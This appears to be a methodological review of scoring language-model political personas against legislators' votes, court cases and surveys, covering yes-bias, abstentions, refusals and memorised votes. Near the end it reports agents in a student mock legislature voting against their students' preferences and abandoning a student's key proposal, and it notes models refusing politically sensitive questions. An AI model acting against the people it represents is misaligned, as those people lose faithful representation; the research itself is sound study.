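Spirling and Quinn (2009), in *Identifying Intra-Party Voting Blocs in the UK House of Commons*, give an example from 1997–2001, when Tony Blair's Labour government faced a Conservative opposition. The table lists five MPs from left to right by their known politics.

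| MP | Role | Optimal Classification rank | NOMINATE position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Corbyn | Most frequent Labour rebel | 419 | −0.56 |
| Dennis Skinner | Labour rebel | 399 | −0.60 |
| John Prescott | Deputy leader of the government | 304 | −0.85 |
| Giles Radice | Labour loyalist | 8.5 | −0.90 |
| William Hague | Conservative leader | 535.5 | 0.90 |

Both methods and a Bayesian model put the left-wing rebels between the Labour loyalists and the Conservatives. When Corbyn voted against Labour bills, he was voting with Hague. Stretching or flipping the scale can't fix this, because the four Labour MPs are in reverse order but Hague is correctly on their right. The gap of nearly 300 ranks between Prescott and Radice is also misleading, because NOMINATE puts them only 0.05 apart.

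A party's apparent position can change quickly when its role changes. Dewan and Spirling (2010), in *Strategic Opposition and Government Cohesion in Westminster Democracies*, compared Labour with the Scottish National Party (SNP), another centre-left party. When both were in opposition at Westminster in 1992–97, they disagreed on 4% of votes (6% in an accompanying chart). In the first Scottish Parliament, from 1999, Labour was in government and the SNP led the opposition, and they disagreed 69% of the time.

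One dimension correctly predicted 95% of votes in the Scottish Parliament. It ran from the governing Labour and Liberal Democrat coalition to the SNP and the Scottish Socialists, with the Conservatives in between, so it had little to do with left and right. Dewan and Spirling argue that opposing every government bill can be rational. If the opposition commits to voting no, the government must write bills that its own doubtful backbenchers will accept, and the opposition may prefer those bills to the ones it would otherwise get.

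Spirling and Quinn group MPs into blocs with similar voting records instead of placing them on a line. In their model, every MP in a bloc has the same probability of voting aye on a given division, and the model estimates the number of blocs from the data. A persona of Corbyn should at least fall in his bloc. This is a weaker test than comparing positions, because the model gives no distance between blocs, and rebels can be scarce. *Rebel Rebel*, an analysis of the 2024–26 session, counts 73 Labour MPs who voted against the whip, and even they did so very rarely. Another approach is to ask people who know the MPs. PoliticsHome describes a left-to-right ranking based on survey judgements, though respondents seemed to assume that MPs from ethnic minorities were more left-wing than they were.

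A persona with the right beliefs can still vote differently from the legislator it models if it doesn't know who is in government. Given only an SNP member's policy views, it could support many of the Labour bills that the member opposed. If its training data come mostly from one period, it may also repeat that period's voting patterns after the parties have swapped between government and opposition. The prompt for each vote should therefore state the date, the governing party and any party instructions.

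### Changing agendas

Members can vote only on what reaches the floor, so a majority party that keeps divisive bills off the agenda also hides its own divisions. When β = 2, a vote with its cutpoint at 1 supplies about 0.07 units of information about a member at −1, while a vote with its cutpoint at −1 supplies 1 unit. About 14 votes that divide the two parties therefore provide as much information about that member as one vote that splits the member's own party.

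Agendas also change over time. Suppose a senator has always wanted a minimum wage of $12. In one Congress, a bill would raise it from $7 to $10, and the senator votes yes. In a later Congress, a bill would raise it from $10 to $15, and the senator votes no. If the analyst scales each Congress separately, the senator may appear to have moved right, even though the senator's views haven't changed.

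Ideal point methods can also miss real movement. If every member and every proposal moved one unit to the left, neither the votes nor the estimated positions would change. An analyst can use members who served in both periods to connect the two scales, but only by assuming something about how much those members moved. The safest comparison uses the content of the proposals, or questions that people answered in both periods.

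Candidates' campaign platforms avoid some of these limits, since candidates can write about almost anything. Meisels and colleagues point out that measures of position from different sources correlate very strongly across all politicians but only weakly within each party. They split each measure into a part shared with the others and a remainder specific to its source. That remainder could come from the floor agenda or from the different audience for a platform. If a persona is built from speeches, then, not every difference from the voting record should be treated as an error.

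A researcher can ask a persona about any policy in any year, but the legislator it imitates voted only on the bills that came up at the time. A 1995 senator left no vote on a bill first proposed in 2020, so there is nothing to check the persona's answer against. Personas of past politicians also risk a new kind of error, because a model trained on text about the following thirty years may give the senator the party's later position. Using only votes from 1995 makes that error easier to catch.

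### Missing votes

Most methods leave out a missed vote or, as Seo and colleagues do, fill it in with the model's own prediction. Both approaches are misleading when a senator misses the vote to avoid taking a side, though harmless when the reason is something like a delayed flight.

In May 2021 the House passed a bill on security at the Capitol by 213 to 212. Three Squad members voted no, and the other three, including Ocasio-Cortez, voted "Present". All six objected to more police funding, but ideal point methods normally treat a "Present" vote as missing, so only the three who voted no would look more conservative. If the other three had also voted no, the bill would have failed by 215 to 213.

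How the analyst codes abstentions can substantially change a legislator's estimated position. The rebel with 15 protests is placed at −0.69 if she votes no on those bills, but at −1.39 if she abstains and the analyst drops the votes. Dropping abstentions can also make a moderate look like a loyalist if she stays away from every vote that splits the party.

One fix is to treat abstention as a third answer with its own probability. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery did something similar for the Supreme Court. They distinguished justices who joined only the majority opinion, those who wrote or joined a concurring opinion, and those who dissented. The average uncertainty in the justices' positions fell from 0.215 to 0.189, though this version also used more cases. Abstentions may be harder to interpret than concurrences, since people abstain for many reasons.

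A persona forced to answer yes or no can't copy a meaningful abstention. If it may decline, the underlying model may refuse questions that its developer considers sensitive, even when the target would answer them. If those refusals were concentrated on abortion or immigration, the persona's estimated position would depend on its answers about other subjects. Researchers should offer "abstain" wherever the target had that choice, and count refusals separately from abstentions.

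### Members who always vote one way

When a member takes the same side on every vote, only the prior keeps the estimated position finite, and how extreme the estimate is depends on both the prior and the number of votes. In this example, every cutpoint is 0, every β has magnitude 2, and the member always takes the conservative side. The entries are the most probable positions under normal priors with mean 0.

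| Number of votes | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.59 | 2.15 |
| 200 | 2.53 | 3.12 |

Suppose a senator has cast 200 such votes and a persona has answered only 20 of the same questions, always on the same side as the senator. With the first prior, D is −0.94 despite this agreement. Using the same 20 questions for both removes the false gap, but the test still can't show whether one is more extreme than the other.

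The protest correction can create this problem. If a rebel's only votes against the liberal side are protests, removing them leaves a completely one-sided record. The robust method can then place her at the liberal end, but how far out she falls depends on the prior.

When Congress never considered a bill too extreme for a member, voting records offer no good way to correct the member's estimated position. Personas are easier to test because a researcher can keep adding more extreme proposals until the persona rejects one. To judge whether the persona rejected proposals at the right point, the researcher would also have to put the same questions to the target or to people with similar views.

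## Language models scaled alongside legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 language models to vote on twenty years of congressional bills, judge court cases and answer a survey, then compared the answers with those of real legislators, justices and voters. The prompts gave the models a role but no particular person to imitate, so the results show the models' positions before a persona prompt shifts them towards anyone else's.

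### Three scales

The congressional scale uses 1,221 floor votes on legislation since January 2007 and the records of 1,327 members of both chambers. The researchers left out procedural votes because it is hard to give a model enough context for them. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House, without assigning a party or state, then described the vote and offered the options "Yay, Nay, Abstain". They then used W-NOMINATE to place members and models together on a two-dimensional map.

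For the judicial scale, the language models ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, choosing one side, the other or neither. A one-dimensional Bayesian IRT model used Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal one.

The third scale comes from 46 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Each model answered them as "a U.S. voter". The scale is the first principal component of the answers, the weighted sum that captures the most variation (32%). Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on it and strong Republicans about +4.2.

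| Scale | The models as a group | Most liberal | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Spread across the gap between the parties | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 |
| Supreme Court | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini |
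| Survey | All on the Democratic side | GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE |

Even the most conservative models on the survey scale were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The models therefore look moderate compared with legislators but strongly liberal compared with voters. Some models also rank very differently on the two scales. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on the congressional scale but among the most liberal on the survey scale, while the reverse is true of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE.

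### How stable the answers are

Aldahoul and colleagues checked stability with κ, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. When a model received exactly the same prompt several times, the median κ was above 0.95. The table shows the results when they changed the wording of the survey prompt. The conversion in the last column assumes that a model supports half of the proposals.

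| Change to the prompt | Average κ | Answers that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine", "state" or "indicate" instead of "pretend" | 0.77 | 88% |
| No voter role | 0.72 | 86% |
| Answer "as an LLM" | 0.62 | 81% |

Changing the verb therefore alters about one answer in eight. That is tolerable for estimating an average position, but it matters for predicting a model's vote on one question.

The averages cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every wording. The ten excluded models include GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Phi 3.5 MoE, the three that switch from one end to the other in the first table.

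### Why models look moderate beside legislators

Part of the contrast comes from the people on each scale. Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding each answer +1 or −1 and taking the variance, which is 4p(1 − p) when a share p of the answers is +1. The median member of Congress had a variance of 0.19, which means voting with the party's majority about 95% of the time. Strong partisans in the survey averaged 0.61, or about 81% of answers on one side, and the models averaged 0.60, or about 82%.

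Suppose every item has a cutpoint of 0 and a β with an absolute value of 2. Someone who takes the liberal side 82% of the time has an ideal point of −0.76, and someone who takes it 95% of the time has one of −1.47. A model that answers like a strong Democrat in the survey would then be only about halfway between the centre and a typical Democratic legislator.

The items also differ in that most survey questions make it obvious which answer is liberal, while descriptions of bills and court cases often don't. On court cases, the typical model split almost evenly between the two parties' appointees. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute this to texts that rarely show which side is conservative.

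Guessing makes a respondent look moderate. In the next table, a model has a true position of −1, half the proposals are liberal, and the model picks at random whenever it can't tell.

| Items on which the model can tell the liberal side | Liberal choices | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | −1.00 |
| Half | 69% | −0.40 |
| One in ten | 54% | −0.08 |

The study can't separate these two explanations, because its legislators and voters answered different questions. Researchers could separate them by giving the models roll calls that survey respondents have also voted on, such as the 27 Senate votes in Jessee's data, and scoring the models against both the senators and the respondents. They could also ask models to vote on bills as ordinary citizens and to answer the survey as members of the House.

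### Why some models change ends

Comparing the models with a different group of people can shift or stretch the scale, but that alone can't reverse the models' order. Guessing doesn't explain the reversals well either, because it should move the weakest models towards the middle, yet the four most liberal models on the judicial scale are all small.

Missing answers are the most likely cause for GLM 5 Turbo. It gave no usable answers when the voter role was removed, and under the three rewordings it gave usable answers to only 19% of questions on average. Its scores on single issues also look wrong. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, 32 of the 39 models listed have exactly the same health care score, −0.21, presumably because they gave the same answers. GLM 5 Turbo scores −0.90 on health care, 1.92 on immigration, and 4.41 on cultural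 issues in the 2024 survey. Ordinary answers seem unlikely to produce such scores, so the scores may come from how the analysis coded non-answers. Nemotron 3 120B also left many questions unanswered when the wording changed.

Phi 3.5 MoE, by contrast, answered about 89% of questions under the rewordings. It was more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns and policing but very liberal on climate, so its overall score depends heavily on which issues a test includes.

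Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, has no position worth interpreting. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options, its κ was −0.10 on the bills of 2023–24. It is at the liberal end of the map covering all ten Congresses, but in a separate comparison limited to the 2023–24 Congress, it was one of the two most Republican-leaning models.

Including the models may also have changed the scales on which they were placed. At most nine justices voted in each case, compared with up to 40 models, and 305 of the cases had no votes from individual justices. Joint scaling can distort human positions under these conditions. It appears to have done so here, since Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch came out closer to the centre than Kennedy, who was the Court's swing vote for years.

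In Congress the risk is greatest on the second dimension, which now explains little of how members vote. A few dozen models that vote alike, and unlike either party, could create a second dimension that mainly separates models from people. Aldahoul and colleagues interpret this dimension as civil rights and social justice, and conclude that the models are very liberal on it. But they also describe the top of the axis as conservative and place most models above the Republicans, which contradicts that conclusion. Estimating the map from legislators alone and then adding the models would show whether the models really differ from legislators on civil rights.

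### Yes votes in three European parliaments

Yes-bias could also make models look moderate in Congress. Control of the House has changed hands several times since 2007, so a model that approved every bill would side with Democrats in some years and Republicans in others. Aldahoul and colleagues don't report how often each model voted yes, but a study of European parliaments provides enough information to estimate that rate.

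In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They asked six small open models and two OpenAI models to vote for or against each motion. They also tested one Norwegian and one Spanish model, each on motions from its own country. The prompt assigned no role and quoted only the part of the motion that proposed an action. They conclude that models side with the left and centre-left in all three countries and disagree most with the right.

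The Dutch figures fit a tendency to approve nearly every motion better than they fit a political leaning. GPT-4o mini agreed with the Socialist Party on 77% of motions and with the agrarian populists of BBB on 69%. It agreed with the far-right PVV on 55%, the progressive D66 on 51% and the centre-right VVD on 41%, its lowest rate. The VVD and D66 were governing together for most of the period, and governing parties have reason to reject motions from the opposition, so a model that approves nearly everything will disagree with them whatever its politics.

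Chen and colleagues report how often each model's votes flipped when they reworded the prompt, both as a share of all motions and as a share of the votes on one side. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of motions the model voted for. By this estimate, the two OpenAI models voted for about 90% of motions in the Netherlands and Norway.

These estimates allow a simple test. If a model picks a share f of motions at random and votes for them, and a party votes for a share r, they will agree on a share fr + (1 − f)(1 − r). The table applies this formula to Norway, using r = 76% for the far-left Red party and r = 18% for the Conservatives. Both values were chosen to fit the data.

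| Model | Votes for | Agreement with Red | If votes were random | Agreement with Conservatives | If votes were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 72% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 71% | 69% | 27% | 26% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 85% | 67% | 68% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 64% | 63% | 37% | 34% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 44% | 46% | 47% | 54% | 54% |

The random votes reproduce every figure to within about three points, so such agreement rates are very weak evidence that the models are left-wing. Studies that score personas against roll calls should also report this baseline, since a persona of a Red politician could reach 71% agreement just by voting for nine in ten motions at random.

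Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on a map based on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic and cultural issues. They used only the parties' data to learn how votes predict those ratings, then applied the same formula to the models. This keeps the models from defining the scale, but it doesn't remove yes-bias. The models were near the middle in the Netherlands, and in Spain they formed a diagonal line, as they might if they differed mainly in how often they voted yes. Two of the nine models tested in Spain agreed more with the far-right Vox than with any other party.

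Researchers found better evidence of a political lean by naming a party as the author of each motion and leaving the text unchanged. A general habit of voting yes can't explain why support falls more when one party is named than when another is. GPT-3.5's score for negative bias was 53% when the named party was the PVV and 12% when it was the Socialist Party. A persona of a PVV voter would have to overcome this bias, which a test without the sponsors' names would miss.

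### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on examples of good responses and feedback on which answers people prefer. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to both versions of three models, ten times each, with the options in both orders. This time, only the human respondents' answers defined the scale.

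| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions | Conservative answers before tuning (2022) | Conservative answers after tuning (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 17% |

After tuning, all three model families stood close to the average strong Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues infer that the later training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean. The shift is large and goes in the same direction in every case, though three families are a small sample.

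It is less clear that the base models were centrists. Qwen's 46% is about what random answers would give. Reversing the options identifies a model that always picks the first one, which is why the researchers dropped Mistral Nemo. But a model that answers "support" to most proposals gives the same answers in either order, and it would also score near the centre if the questions were balanced. Tuning may have given these models a political position where they had none, rather than moving them away from the centre.

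The same caution applies to the finding that tuning makes models more consistent. The variance, 4p(1 − p), depends only on how one-sided the answers are. Carla, who is mildly liberal on taxes and mildly conservative on abortion, gets the maximum variance, and so does Ana, who has extreme views on both.

Scores on separate issues are more informative. Mistral Large was more liberal than the average strong Democrat on health care, immigration and abortion, but its policing score of 0.84 was close to that of the average strong Republican. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores were to the left of strong Democrats and about 3% to the right of strong Republicans. Each score is based on only four to eight questions, so changing a couple of answers can shift it substantially.

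### Open answers and refusals

People rarely ask a language model to choose between "support" and "oppose", so Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations that Americans had had with older versions of ChatGPT and put the opening questions to five newer models. Three other models judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. All five leaned liberal overall, but most replies were neutral, and the judges agreed with each other only modestly (κ = 0.38). Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative models in the survey, gave liberal replies 15 percentage points more often than conservative ones. The difference was 7 points for Grok 4.1 Fast, because it gave many replies of both kinds.

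An experiment with 1,523 participants also tested whether these leanings influence people. Models told to argue one side moved opinions by about 11 points more than models left to discuss the issue naturally, which had no detectable effect.

In open conversation a model can also decline to take a side. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, treat this as a separate behaviour with its own score. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and let models respond freely. Another model then classified each response as one of four degrees of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". The analysis has two stages:

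1. A two-parameter logistic model estimates how prone each model is to refuse, using every response.
2. A second model estimates left-right position from the remaining responses. It extends the logistic model to graded answers, with a separate threshold for each step between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

The respondents were GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that the researchers had trained themselves.

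| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% refused | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% refused | 3.5% | 12.6% |

When the original models did answer, they scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid political positions and are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

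Forcing a model to choose an answer reveals a lean that open answers may not show, but it also produces opinions that the model would rarely express unprompted. In the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave usable answers to 98% of the questions, even when the prompt told it to answer as a language model.

GPT-3.5's balanced score in the second stage is based on only the 7% of responses in which it took a side, about 820 out of 11,025. These responses were probably to the less contentious statements. Treating refusal separately doesn't show which side the model would have taken on the rest.

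The sample also contains only six models, each of which responded to every statement 105 times. The resulting 630 responses per statement satisfy the rule of thumb of at least five respondents per item only if each run counts as a separate respondent. Estimating an item's discrimination requires many respondents with different positions, which repeated runs of one model don't supply. Here the discriminations mostly describe how two pairs of deliberately biased models differ. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and its two-stage design is more valuable than its estimates.

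For persona models, the first stage could compare the model's refusals with the target's abstentions or "don't know" answers, and the second could compare their positions. GLM 5 Turbo would then get a high refusal score and a position with a wide interval, instead of ranking among the most liberal models.

### A role is not a target

None of these studies measures fidelity to an individual, because a role such as "U.S. voter" doesn't specify which voter the model should match. The voter role also had little effect, since removing it changed the answers only slightly more than replacing "pretend" with another verb did. A persona prompt this general will mostly elicit the model's default answers.

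The role can still be tested as a description of the whole electorate, and on some issues the models are far off. On health care, the median voter scored 0.39 and most models scored −0.21, a gap of more than half the distance between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. But on gun control, many models matched the median voter's score of 0.33 exactly.

"Member of the House" is a worse description because it covers two groups with very different records. The models were spread across the gap between the parties, where there are hardly any members. A position in that gap may be a reasonable average of all 435 members, but it poorly represents nearly every individual member.

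The further a persona is from a model's default position, the further the prompt has to move the model. After instruction tuning, the three models in the comparison with base models scored about −2.75 on the 2022 survey scale. From there, the prompt has to move a model only a few tenths of a point to match an average strong Democrat, but about seven points to match an average strong Republican. If it moves the model only part of the way in each case, the Republican persona will end up much further from its target. Tests with named politicians can show how far a prompt moves a model in practice.

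## Personas of particular politicians and people, tested on their votes

When a prompt names one legislator, researchers can compare the persona's votes with the legislator's own. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) did this for 710 members and 47 important votes from 2024, a total of 27,770 individual decisions.

### The European Parliament

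Each prompt listed the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of like-minded national parties). To describe the proposal, it quoted, in random order and without the names of people or parties, speeches that the groups' representatives had made before the vote. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose for, against or abstain.

Llama 3.1 70B did best of the four models, with a weighted F1 score of 0.793. For each answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of real cases it finds. The weighted score is the average of the three F1 scores, weighted by how common each answer is, so 0.793 doesn't mean 79% agreement. About 77% of the real votes were for, 17% against and 6% abstentions. A program that always answered "for" would therefore agree with the members 77% of the time, but its weighted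 F1 would be only 0.666 because it would score zero on the other two answers.

| Group | Personas | Always "for" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (far left) | 0.711 | 0.521 | 0.190 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.099 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.015 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| ECR (conservative right) | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.309 |
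| ID (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | 0.394 |

The scores are highest for the groups where the personas help least. Renew members voted for nearly everything, so always answering "for" predicts their votes as well as the personas do. For ID, the personas raise the score a lot but still get many votes wrong.

Some of those mistakes by right-wing personas look like the model's defaults. For example, ECR personas approved energy rules for buildings that most ECR members opposed. Other mistakes look like caricature, such as ID personas opposing measures on ozone-depleting substances and waste shipments that most ID members supported. These errors would partly cancel if an analyst averaged the gap D over all right-wing personas.

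The personas almost never abstained. Qwen 2.5 72B abstained more often than Llama, but only 13% of its abstentions were correct, and it predicted fewer than 10% of the real ones. Most real abstentions came from groups that were usually in opposition, and Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the simulation did not capture the coalition tactics behind them.

Party accounted for most of what the personas got right. In a test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the member's name alone gave a score of 0.681. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. A simpler method scored 0.762. It used a small language model to judge whether each group's spokesperson supported the proposal, then assigned that position to the whole group. This method had an advantage because its input identified the group behind each speech, but simulating every member separately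 still scored only 0.03 higher.

Predicted votes varied within national parties nearly as much as real votes did (a median variance of 0.11 against 0.13). But the models could match this variance without identifying which members rebelled, and Kreutner and colleagues found that they struggled to predict when centrists would break with their group.

### Approving by default

Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each approved 43 of the 47 proposals, and Llama 3.1 8B approved 46. The speeches might have caused this, since about two thirds of them supported the proposals. To test this, Kreutner and colleagues had a model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite side. Approvals fell from 43 to 32 for the larger Llama and from 46 to 38 for the smaller one, so both still approved most of the proposals. The Qwen models' votes did not change.

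The researchers also gave the reversed speeches to the larger Llama's personas, this time without written reasoning, and the score fell from 0.772 to 0.753. Far-left and far-right personas changed their votes much more often than centrist ones. Kreutner and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't consistently represent views that differ from their defaults. That may be right, but a persona that approves everything won't change its votes either. The speeches were also nearly all the information the personas had about a proposal, so a real conservative who had read nothing else might have switched too.

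These votes make it very hard to distinguish a centre-left position from a habit of approving proposals. The centre-left S&D group opposed only two of the 47, on gene-edited crops and vehicle emissions, so a model with no political leaning that always answered "for" would appear to vote much like an S&D member.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found the opposite habit in two newer models. He asked models without personas to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of them and Mistral Large on 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. No other model differed significantly from an even split. Mistral's share of yes votes was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

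The wording of a question also affects a model's answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. When the English questions offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time. When Braun asked the same questions in a yes-or-no form, such as "Is this clause valid?", it answered "no" 63% of the time. Most of the models also answered "no" more often when he asked whether they *disagreed*, so scepticism about the clauses doesn't explain the result.

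A bias in either direction shifts θ, so testers need to measure it for their own model, language and wording. A correction taken from another study could easily have the wrong sign.

### Members of the US House

An earlier system, described by Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, simulated 432 members of the US House in the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. It gave each persona a much fuller profile, with details of the member's life and district, the bills they had sponsored and 20 of their past votes. The simulation then had three steps:

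1. The persona considers the bill as a trustee, as a delegate and as a follower of its party leaders.
2. Personas of the party leaders, the committee chair and members with a special interest in the bill vote first.
3. The other personas see those simulated votes and then cast their own.

With GPT-4o mini, the system predicted between 91.3% and 92.1% of votes correctly, depending on how the researchers split the data. In the split with the least training data, it predicted 91.8% correctly, compared with 80.9% for a version of the ideal point model. That version estimates a bill's location from its text, because an ordinary ideal point model can't estimate a bill's cutpoint before anyone has voted on it.

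Accuracy fell to 83.4% without the past votes and to 80.7% without the step in which leaders vote first. But personas given every available past vote were less accurate than those given a sample of 20. Li and colleagues suggest that a long record leads the model to give less weight to the rest of the profile.

Li and colleagues don't report a party-line baseline, so their 92% figure can't show that the personas captured anything about individual members. In the congressional votes that Aldahoul and colleagues collected, the median member sided with their party's majority about 95% of the time. A persona that always followed the party would match such a member on about 95% of votes and be wrong on every vote where the member broke with the party. This isn't a fair comparison with the 92% figure, because the two sets of votes differ and nobody knows a party's position with certainty in advance.

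### Memorised votes

A persona can also match a vote because the model's training data covered it. Suppose a model has memorized 30% of a member's old votes and correctly predicts 70% of the rest. It will agree with the member on 79% of old votes (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70) but on only 70% of new ones. The memorized votes also move the persona's estimated position towards the member's, so comparing ideal points doesn't avoid the problem.

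A model can fairly use a politician's earlier record, since a human expert would use it too. The test is compromised only if the model's training data included the votes it has to predict. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama partly because its published training cutoff falls before 16 January 2024, the date of the first vote they used. Qwen's developers haven't disclosed a cutoff.

The risk is greater for Political Actor Agent, because GPT-4o mini came out in 2024 and its training data could cover several years of House votes. When Li and colleagues replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.8%. Swapping the names of members with different views lowered it to 90.1%. These small drops suggest that the system doesn't depend much on names. But a profile that lists a member's birthplace, committees and number of children can still identify them,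 and the model may reproduce how each party voted on a bill from the bill's content alone.

Hiding names removes useful information as well as cues to memory, so a model's accuracy could fall even if it had memorised nothing. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a study of 2,795 factual claims, addresses this by running the same test on a control model trained before the outcomes were known. If hiding names lowers a recent model's accuracy by ten points and the control's by four, the estimated effect of memory is the remaining six points.

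Overall accuracy can hide the effect of masking. In the fact-checking study, masking made the recent models answer "false" more often. Because 68% of the claims were false, their extra correct answers on false claims nearly made up for the losses on true ones, and accuracy changed by only about three points. In a parliament that approves 77% of what it votes on, a shift towards yes could hide memorisation in the same way, so testers should report accuracy separately for yes and no votes.

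Votes cast after a model's release are the cleanest test, but they accumulate slowly. Switzerland holds about ten referendums a year, so it would take two years to test a new model on twenty. Barmettler compared how often models matched the Swiss result before and after their release. Agreement fell from 80% to 75% for Command A and from 75% to 62.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. He takes the lack of a significant drop as evidence against pure memorisation. However, each model had only eight later referendums, so a single one could change its agreement rate by 12.5 percentage points. The comparison is also little help with GPT-5.4, which matched the result in 47 of the 48 referendums and may have remembered many of them.

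Parliaments vote far more often, but a new session can bring a new government or agenda. A persona may then do worse on the new votes for reasons unrelated to memory. Scoring a party-line rule on both the old and the new votes would show how much harder the new ones are.

### Agents for private citizens

Most people have no public voting record, so a model is unlikely to have memorised their choices. But researchers have to collect those choices themselves, and they often collect very few.

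*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), written by a Stanford instructor with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a class in which thirty undergraduates each built an agent to vote for them. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would be used to test the agents. In class, they explained their views to Claude Haiku 4.5 however they liked. One asked for rapid questions on hard-to-predict topics, while another had Claude argue with him. Each agent's prompt contained what its student had said, and the agents matched 62% of their students' votes on average.

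Ten votes provide very little information about any one agent. This table gives 95% intervals for an agent's long-run rate of agreement, calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well in small samples.

| Matches out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

An agent that matched six votes could be much worse than chance or quite good. Distinguishing a match rate of 62% from 50% for a single agent would take about 63 votes.

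The class average is more precise. Its interval would run from about 57% to 67% if the 300 decisions were independent, but every agent faced the same ten proposals, and a different ten might have been easier or harder. If the match rate varied between proposals with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for proposals of this kind would widen to about 48% to 76%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin flip. An agent that always gave the most popular answer might be a more demanding baseline than a coin, since it might have done better than 62%.

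Two agents matched all ten votes. The instructors put the odds of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were flipping coins, but for thirty agents the probability of at least two perfect scores is about 1 in 2,450. Their figure would be right for 22 agents, so perhaps some students' agents weren't scored. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the probability would be about 1 in 38. Some agents may well have been better than others, but those two students may also have been easier to predict. As the instructors acknowledge, it is too early to credit the interviewing techniques used for these two agents.

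The following week, the agents could trade votes for tokens in a mock legislature. One voted against all of its student's preferences, and another abandoned the proposal its student cared about most. An agent that predicts someone's votes in isolation may still represent that person badly when it bargains.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026) had many more choices to work with in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, which is about the idea that software agents could let citizens take part in far more decisions than they have time for. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained small language models on the choices and demographic details of half the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from their demographic details alone. The four best models he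 highlights, all from 2024 or earlier, predicted between 69% and 77% of choices correctly.

He compared them with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When a left-wing participant had chosen one of Lula's proposals over one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

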